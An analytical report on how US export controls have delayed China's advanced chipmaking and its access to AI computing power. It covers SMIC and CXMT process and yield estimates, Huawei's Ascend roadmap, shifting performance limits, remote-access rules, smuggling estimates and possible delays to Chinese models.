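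In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report the most detailed public measurements, comparing the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's 6 nm process. They calculated transistor density from the sizes of two standard circuits. SMIC's N+3 process came to 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's to 107.7 million. SMIC had therefore matched the density of a process for which TSMC uses EUV. However, the finest wires on N+3 appear to need quadruple patterning, while TSMC's need only double patterning.

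Those wires are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm on the processors Intel currently ships on 18A. Half-pitch alone would therefore put SMIC ahead of Intel, but SMIC's N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the densest version of 18A. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. When two manufacturers arrange their wiring differently, half-pitch can mislead just as node names can.

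TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC's N+3 process is significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. An earlier Huawei laptop processor was a 5 nm chip, but a teardown showed that TSMC had made it in 2020, before Huawei lost access, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. Observers had suspected that SMIC made it, so stockpiled chips can be mistaken for a new national milestone. Jordamøn (2026) writes in *Two Can Play at That Game* that SMIC is running pilot production at 5 nm, but nobody has identified a product.

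SMIC's recent pace gives a rough date for 5 nm. The area of a standard circuit is proportional to its height times the spacing of the transistor gates. From N+2 to N+3, the height fell from 252 to 228 nm and the spacing from about 63 to 57 nm:

density gain = (252 × 63) / (228 × 57) ≈ 1.22

The two phones came out about two and a quarter years apart, so density grew by about 9 percent a year. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that another version without EUV could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's 5 nm. At the same pace, the wait after N+3 would be

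ln(137.8/113.4) / ln(1.093) ≈ 2.2 years

which puts volume production in the second half of 2027. They expect this step to be harder than the last one, with less room for error in several layers at once, so 2027 is better read as the earliest likely date. David Dai of the broker Bernstein goes further and thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink any more with the tools they have.

### Yield and the number of wafers

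Even at 7 nm, SMIC discards many of its chips. Industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made with older tools at about 40 percent, compared with a usual 80 percent. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) mentions a rumour of 30 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process. No single yield figure fits all products, because a large AI processor is more likely to contain a defect than a small phone processor.

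At a 40 percent yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers as normal to make the same number of good chips, and the extra exposures keep each wafer in the lithography machines longer. A shortage of machines therefore limits output even after the process works. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, August 2026) describes SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class contract manufacturer, with 93.7 percent of its total capacity in use. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong. This would add factories, but they would need the same kinds of machines.

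The official ambitions are much larger. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia, as relayed by MForum.ru, put China's capacity for 7 and 5 nm chips at 20,000 wafers a month, with plans for 100,000 within one or two years and 500,000 by 2030. For comparison, SMIC's total capacity for chips of every kind was about 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, counted as 200 mm wafers. In the 300 mm wafers that advanced chips use, that is

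1.12 million / 2.25 ≈ 500,000

The goal for 2030 is therefore to make as many advanced wafers as SMIC now makes of all types. Growing from 20,000 to 500,000 in four years requires an increase of about 124 percent a year. SMIC's total grew 10 percent in the year to September.

### Memory chips

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, started later than SMIC but has advanced further relative to its rivals in some products. DRAM makers label successive generations below 20 nm as 1x, 1y, 1z and 1a. Ahmad and Wagner took apart Huawei phones and found that some contained CXMT memory about as dense as other companies' 1z memory. Other phones in the same series contained Samsung's newer 1a memory.

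| Product | CXMT production | First production elsewhere | Lag in years | CXMT's reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, about 1x | 2019 | 2016 | about 3½ | – |
| DRAM, about 1z | first identified in early 2025 | second half of 2019 | about 5½ | – |
| HBM2 | 2024 | 2016 | about 8½ | unknown |
| HBM3 | 2026 | 2022 | about 4 | about 20% |
| HBM3E | limited, around the end of 2026 | early 2024 | almost 3 | 20–30% |

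The HBM2 date comes from a DigiTimes report. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* says this would be about two years earlier than expected. The lag fell from more than eight years for HBM2 to less than three for HBM3E, but this may overstate the speed of progress, because the dates mark the start of production and CXMT hasn't yet reached a normal yield on HBM3 or HBM3E.

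Two separate losses account for the HBM3 figure. According to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which cites the Korean newspaper Chosun, only 25 to 30 percent of the eight-layer stacks work at first, and about 70 percent of those pass the final tests:

0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18 and 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21

In December 2026 the Hindustan Times also reported that a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 was usable. For HBM3E, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, so the lag of almost three years understates how far CXMT is behind.

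Stacking magnifies small differences in yield. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it, the stack's yield is the yield per layer raised to the eighth power. A stack yield of 27 percent then corresponds to about 85 percent per layer, and 70 percent to about 96 percent. If CXMT raised its yield per layer from 85 to 92 percent, its stack yield would rise to about 51 percent. Current yields are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many years CXMT needs, since a modest improvement in each layer's yield could nearly double its output.

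It is also unclear how much of the gap in HBM is due to export controls. HBM doesn't require the latest lithography, and American toolmakers received licences to supply CXMT when it was preparing to make HBM2. The hard part is drilling thousands of tiny vertical connections through each chip and bonding the layers, which the Korean companies have practised for over a decade. CXMT would probably have had low yields at first whatever tools it used.

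### Huawei's processors: dates and deliveries

Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI processors and depends on SMIC to make them. Since September 2025, Huawei has published a schedule for these processors, as Nvidia does for its own.

| Processor | Date given in September 2025 | Outcome or date given in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | on sale about March 2026 |
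| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026 | on order |
| Ascend 960DT | fourth quarter of 2027 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | fourth quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 |

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the two Ascend 960 dates in the table. Huawei originally planned a single Ascend 960 and then split it into two versions, so only the DT version is planned for three quarters earlier. That date is also just an announcement, which nobody outside Huawei can check until the processor ships. Huawei has so far clearly met one of the dates in the table.

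Huawei's quantities are much less impressive than its dates. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted it couldn't supply enough processors. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent because of component shortages. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend processors that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* reports that he also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

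For 2026, Jordamøn gives a target of 750,000 units of the 950PR. In testimony to the Senate, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's output that year would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors, against 6.89 million for the United States. The two figures are compatible. Feith says Nvidia's best processors are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, so 750,000 Huawei processors would be worth

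750,000 / 8 ≈ 94,000 to 750,000 / 5 = 150,000

of Nvidia's. Huawei could therefore meet both its date and its unit target and still produce only one or two percent as much computing power as American companies. An Ascend launch isn't always evidence about Chinese factories either, since teardowns have found chips made by TSMC inside some earlier Ascend processors.

Huawei also has a density target for 2031, equal to that of the 1.4 nm-class processes planned by foreign manufacturers. It expects to reach the target by stacking layers of logic, and it counts the transistors in all the layers per square millimetre of package. By that measure, it would reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same measure to a processor that AMD planned for 2026 and got 460 million. Even if Huawei meets its target, it will be more than five years behind.

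### A Chinese EUV machine

The Chinese government is trying to remove the main obstacle by building its own EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen, some formerly at ASML, finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, uses parts from older ASML equipment and produces EUV light, but hasn't made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

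The mirrors are a serious difficulty, because Chinese institutes can't yet match the precision of ASML's supplier, Carl Zeiss. The light source is another. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware describes one from Langdao Silex that produces over 15 watts, and puts a commercial version three to five years away. ASML's source had reached 250 watts by 2017. The difference is larger than it looks, because Langdao seems to measure the light where the laser creates it, before the mirrors absorb most of it.

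Working chips would also come well before volume production. In 2012 the light sources in ASML's early EUV machines delivered up to 11 watts while exposing wafers, and high-volume manufacturing followed seven years later. Chinese engineers know that the method works and can copy much of it. If they need half as long as that after a first working chip in 2028 to 2030, volume production would start around 2032 to 2034. The record of EUV forecasts elsewhere suggests that even those dates could be too early.

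### What would have happened without the controls?

SMIC was already years behind TSMC before the controls began, so its lag doesn't measure the delay they caused. That delay depends on when SMIC would have reached each milestone without the controls, which can be estimated in several ways.

China's own plans provide one baseline for measuring the delay. In 2014 the government called for volume production at 16/14 nm by 2020, and SMIC started in late 2019. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote in December 2020 that the 7 nm process would be ready for trial production in April 2021, and that work on 5 and 3 nm was waiting for EUV machines. If volume production followed a year after trial production, it would have begun in spring 2022 for 7 nm. If SMIC then took two years to move from 7 to 5 nm, as TSMC did, volume production at 5 nm would have begun in spring 2024.

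Official targets can be unrealistic, though. A much-quoted goal was for China to make 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025. In 2020, factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about a sixth of them, so missing that goal is very weak evidence of how much export controls have delayed chipmaking.

Another baseline is SMIC's earlier lag behind TSMC, which was almost four years at 28 nm and about four and a half at 14 nm. If the lag had stayed at four and a half years, SMIC would have reached 7 nm in autumn 2022 and 5 nm in autumn 2024. If the lag had kept growing by about nine months with each generation, SMIC would have reached 7 nm in mid-2023 and 5 nm in mid-2026.

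| Milestone | Date without controls | Actual or projected date | Estimated delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2020 | late 2019 | 0 |
| 7 nm | spring 2022 to mid-2023 | about early 2023 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 nm | spring 2024 to mid-2026 | second half of 2027 to late 2028 | 1 to 4½ |
| DRAM, about 1z | early 2023 to early 2025 | early 2025 | 0 to 2 |
| HBM3 | no good baseline | 2026 | direction unclear |

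For 5 nm, the shortest estimate of the delay runs from mid-2026, the latest estimated date without controls, to the second half of 2027. The longest runs from spring 2024 to late 2028, which allows an extra year for the next process. Part of this delay is still only projected, but mid-2026 passed about half a year ago.

The DRAM range comes from CXMT's lag, which grew from three and a half years to five and a half after the October 2022 rules. The controls delayed CXMT by two years if they caused all of that growth, and not at all if its lag would have grown anyway, as SMIC's had.

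Export controls might even have brought forward China's production of HBM. Without them, Huawei could have kept buying memory from Korea, and CXMT would have had fewer customers for a product with such poor yields. The same may be true of SMIC's 7 nm process. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and didn't need SMIC for its best processors until the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. GlobalFoundries and UMC, two contract manufacturers with full access to foreign tools, chose to stop at 12 to 14 nm because newer processes were too expensive. Without the controls, SMIC might have done the same.

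Stockpiles and state money complicate the estimate further, because what can be seen is only a net effect:

net delay = time lost to missing tools − time gained from extra money and captive customers

Tools bought before each rule took effect reduced the delay, so a ban without warning might have caused a longer one. The net effect of the controls also depends on how much of China's state funding is a response to them. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The first round came years before the controls, so the government clearly wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls may have contributed to the later increases.

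### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that they restrict exactly the steps that are hardest to copy. China still has no EUV production, and no domestic immersion machine has been confirmed in production use. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the MATCH Act, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. Even a Chinese telecoms expert, Xiang Ligang, told the state newspaper Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Supporters therefore argue that the remaining gaps in the controls should be closed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the MATCH Act is critical to protecting the allies' lead.

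Critics reply that every restriction gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from local suppliers they would otherwise have ignored. Bernstein estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Those sales pay for research and give the toolmakers experience in real factories, while foreign rivals lose revenue that funds their own research. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, a local company could hire ASML's staff there and take the machines apart. Industry observers in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* call the trend irreversible whatever Washington does.

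Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tools and different periods. Local suppliers have gained most in steps such as etching and deposition. In lithography, the Shanghai company SMEE says its machines have processed more than ten million wafers on production lines, but these are dry rather than immersion machines. More local tools can therefore make Chinese factories harder to cut off without bringing 5 nm production closer. China would benefit later, if its own immersion and EUV machines eventually work and further controls lose their force.

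Forecasts of market share are weak evidence for either side. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. The research firm TrendForce puts the foreign share at 34 percent in 2025, which implies a Chinese share of 66 percent, so the two firms must be measuring different things. A share can also rise without any increase in production. If Chinese companies supplied 40 of every 100 processors and their output stayed the same, their share would reach 90 percent once imports fell from 60 to about four. China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia processors to promote domestic ones, so part of the forecast rise may reflect lower imports rather than higher Chinese production.

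## How far have limits on chip sales delayed access to computing power?

American limits on chip sales have probably put China one to two and a half years behind in how much computing power it has for AI. Chinese companies softened the effect by buying processors designed to stay just under the limits, renting others abroad and smuggling in several hundred thousand more. A country can import or rent chips that it can't make, so these controls mainly affect its volume dates. The United States restricted renting abroad in November 2026, and it is too early to measure how much this will add to the delay.

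### How a performance limit ages

In the 1990s the United States used a computer's rating in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide whether export rules covered it. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell China a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use or above 2,000 for military use. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the civilian limit five times in two and a half years.

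| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 73 percent a year, largely because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

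If L is the limit, P is the performance of an ordinary new machine and g is the factor by which P grows each year, ordinary machines reach the limit after

useful life = ln(L/P) / ln(g)

If computer speeds grow 73 percent a year, ordinary machines reach a limit set at ten times their current speed in about four years, and a limit set at twice their current speed in 15 months. A 1997 law made this problem worse by requiring the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising one of the limits. At the same growth rate, computers became nearly a third faster during the notice period.

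If a government leaves the limit unchanged, the control covers more and more everyday products, and a buyer who obeys it falls another year behind every year. But the limit applies to each machine separately, so the buyer can still get more total computing power by connecting many machines that are each below it.

### The 2015 denial

In June 2013 Tianhe-2, a supercomputer later installed in Guangzhou, became the fastest in the world at 33.9 petaflops. It had 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. Its designers at China's National University of Defense Technology planned to use more Intel parts to raise its peak speed from 55 to about 100 petaflops in 2015.

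In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it would need a licence to supply these parts, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department added the university and three supercomputer centres, in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha, to the Entity List. It said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phis. It presented the upgrade in September 2017, and the upgraded computer appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018 with a measured speed of 61.4 petaflops and a peak of 100.7. By then another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, had been faster for two years. It entered the list in June 2016 with a measured speed of 93 petaflops and a peak of 125, using 40,960 processors designed in China.

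| Milestone | Planned | Actual | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 reaches a peak of about 100 petaflops | 2015 | late 2017 to June 2018 | +2 to +2½ |
| Any Chinese machine reaches that speed | 2015 | June 2016 | about +½ |

The denial probably didn't cause China to build the Sunway machine. Its designers had already used Chinese processors in a supercomputer in 2011, and the Sunway chip must have been far along in development in early 2015, since it was running in a full system by mid-2016.

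The licence denial may not account for the whole delay to Tianhe-2. Observers expected the upgrade to use Intel's next Xeon Phi, which didn't go on general sale until June 2016. Even with a licence, the upgrade might have been half a year late, so the denial probably delayed it by one and a half to two years.

Replacing the processors for one supercomputer is also much easier than replacing those for an AI industry. The Sunway machine needed about 41,000 processors, which would take about 410 wafers if each wafer yielded 100 working processors. Chinese AI companies use the equivalent of millions of advanced processors.

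### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes US export rules, has also restricted AI processors by performance. Its measure is total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS used the second condition to identify chips suited to training large models, because that work involves many chips that constantly exchange results.

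The limits covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing just the link speed. It cut that to 400 gigabytes a second and sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100 and H100.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
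| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | allowed with a licence from January 2026 |

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the best in the world. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of these chips, called H800s, to train its V3 model. The first rule may have raised the cost of training by slowing the links between chips, but it probably had little effect on how much computing power China bought.

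BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the rule's condition on link speed and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without the density limit, a company could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

By then, even a graphics card for computer games exceeded the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

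Nvidia also designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. A chip of its density needed a licence if its TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20's was 2,370. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster. Running a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so TPP greatly understates how useful the H20 was for this.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 after all. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Nvidia had expected the ban to cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is

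$8 billion / $12,000 ≈ 670,000 chips

with the same total TPP as about 100,000 H100s. But the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the July reversal didn't restore all of these sales.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. An exporter must show that production for China won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. BIS also requires the buyer to have security procedures and the chips to be independently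 tested in the United States.

The figure of 21,000 is 4.4 times the 2022 limit, an increase of about 57 percent a year. Limits rose faster from 1996 to 2002, but computers below those limits needed no licence, while an H200 still needs one.

This time the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The Korea Times reports that the government first resisted the H200 and later let a few companies buy limited quantities. The delay left Nvidia with unsold H200s and a $400 million charge in the first half of the year. According to the Hindustan Times, many of the chips are said to be stored in Hong Kong, and China could let them in if the shortage worsens. Global Times has since reported a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H200.

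The shortage of H200s in Chinese data centres in 2026 was partly a result of China's own industrial policy. China gave up a useful processor under that policy: Feith told the Senate that Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind even the H100. Attributing the whole shortage to American controls would therefore overstate their effect.

### Orders from foreign factories

A Chinese company can also design its own AI processor and order it from a manufacturer such as TSMC. After teardowns found TSMC's chips inside Huawei's Ascend processors, BIS issued a foundry rule in January 2025. It required manufacturers to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below was a restricted AI chip, unless they could show otherwise. One way to show this was to confirm that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

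For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS planned to raise the transistor limit from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The increases were meant to keep the limit from becoming outdated, but they average only about 7 percent a year. If transistor density grew 26 percent a year, as the ITRS forecast, a chip of fixed size would go from 30 to 40 billion transistors in 15 months.

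In November 2026 BIS removed several ways for Chinese designers to show that a chip was harmless. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Most Chinese designers would then have to use 28 or 40 nm, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's 28 nm process went into volume production in 2011, so a designer who can get neither a licence nor capacity at SMIC would have to use a process about 15 years old.

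The 16/14 nm limit has also started to affect ordinary products. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC paused shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied. It quotes a source who says the rule also affects chips for smartphones and self-driving cars. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who can't use the simpler route open to those in Taiwan and many allied countries.

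### Renting computing power abroad

A company can train a model on rented chips. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated this requirement. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

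BIS had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity wasn't exporting anything to its customer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government may have deliberately let Chinese companies keep renting computing power. Renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept them as customers of American cloud providers and left the United States with something to restrict later.

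BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts renting to such customers also needs a licence. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt. BIS also required a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk of smuggling through those countries, but it exempted American-owned companies.

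Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP. That equals

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The 760 H100s that the limit allows can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in three months at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A common estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about ten times as many. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between sites. The limit will become stricter with time, as processors get faster and the largest clusters keep growing. It already allows only about 330 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which came out in 2024.

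The rule still lets Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An analyst quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The data-centre rule applies there too, but BIS would have to find out who the final customer was.

BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. It is unclear how strictly BIS will enforce the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS will review licence applications case by case, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the most likely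 outcome as a middle path between strict enforcement and bargaining with China.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The Institute for Progress puts China's total supply in 2026 at 4.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* explains that this figure combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The institute estimates that nearly a quarter of the supply, about a million H100-equivalents, is rented abroad and another fifth, roughly 900,000, is smuggled.

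CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known smuggling cases. It estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports up to the end of 2025. Its estimate including undetected cases has a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases alone are almost half the median, so smuggling must have been substantial even if the estimate of undetected cases is poor.

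China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If servers cost about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents. This separate estimate is only an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate, but it covers a single route.

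Remote access is harder to count because no chips cross the Chinese border. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent. A 60 percent increase would make rented chips about 38 percent of the new total (0.6/1.6). ChinaTalk also estimated the rented share at more than a third in April 2026, but by November it had built a new model and lowered its estimate to about a fifth.

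| Estimate | Covers | H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 (chips of any type) | 10% of training capacity acquired that year (range 1–40%) |
| Epoch AI | smuggled up to end of 2025 | 660,000 | about a third |
| Institute for Progress | smuggled, 2026 | about 900,000 | a fifth |
| Institute for Progress | rented, 2026 | 1 million | nearly a quarter |
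| King | rented, May 2026 | – | 38% or more |
| ChinaTalk | rented, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | a fifth |

The two most recent estimates of renting are close to each other, though that may partly be luck. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April, estimates the total only to within a factor of ten. It attributes this uncertainty mainly to smuggling and remote access, the two sources that matter most for judging the controls.

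Shares of the total can also be misleading, because scattered chips are less useful for training a large model than chips in a single big cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models.

### From missing chips to years

The Institute for Progress expected China's total to grow from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with the rented part growing from 1 to 2.8 million. If China lost all rented capacity and replaced none of it, it would have 6.0 million instead of 8.8 million. The rest of its supply grows from 3.6 to 6.0 million in about a year, so the delay at the end of 2027 would be

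ln(8.8/6.0) / ln(6.0/3.6) ≈ 0.75 years

or nine months. ChinaTalk's own estimate is six months. Nine months seems close to an upper limit, since BIS will probably grant some licences and some customers will find other ways to rent.

Estimating the effect of all the controls since 2022 is harder, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to one. In Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, Goldman Sachs forecasts 2026 investment of $764 billion for large American technology companies and $102 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5. If computing power had followed investment, China would have about 2.1 times as much as it does, and at its expected growth the delay is

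ln(16/7.5) / ln(8.8/4.6) ≈ 1.2 years

This is probably too low, because Chinese companies might have invested more if they had been able to buy the best chips. Before the 2023 rule, China made up a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If China had kept a fifth and American companies had bought three-fifths, the ratio would be 3 and the delay about 2.6 years. But American spending on AI has grown so fast since then that China might not have kept its share even without controls.

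Both estimates are higher because they include the effect of China's own restrictions on the H20 and H200. They also treat all H100-equivalents as interchangeable, so they are of little use for judging how much longer China takes to assemble one very large cluster.

### Are Chinese models already late?

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, was expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. VOA, citing a Reuters report of 26 November, said the model was behind schedule, and one source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, but only if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power.

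The report about Zhipu came a week after the rule took effect. By then, a model due in November should have finished, or nearly finished, pretraining, the months-long first stage that uses most of the computing power. Data centres that already rented to Chinese companies also have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule can therefore explain a delay to the model only if operators cut off customers early, or if Zhipu still needed rented chips for the last stages of training or to run the model for users.

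Some operators may well have acted early. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report of unused capacity in the region's data centres. BIS has also claimed that many of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023, which gives operators a reason to stop immediately. But Zhipu doesn't seem to be the most exposed company. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu has been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware.

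Limits on distillation could also be delaying models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and American companies have recently made this harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these measures would probably affect Chinese companies sooner than the chip rule would. Distilled data is used mainly after pretraining, so a shortage of it can delay a model that is almost finished. Moonshot denies that distillation caused the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

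Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress analysis that puts the American lead at about six and a half months, and estimates that it would be 13 months without distillation. If that is right, American companies could double their lead by stopping distillation completely, even if China's supply of chips didn't change.

Benchmark scores don't separate these causes either. Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could widen to about nine months, from three to six, but that estimate includes the effect of distillation limits. Tom's Hardware also notes that Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of AI models, recently made a change to its method that lowered Chinese models' relative scores.

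The estimate for Moonshot can at least be checked for plausibility. If the time needed to train a model is inversely proportional to the available computing power, losing a third of it turns six months into

6 / (1 − 1/3) = 9 months

The interval would reach a year only if Moonshot lost half its computing power. That is possible because Moonshot relies on rented computing power more than most companies do, but it could respond by training a smaller model or using its chips more efficiently.

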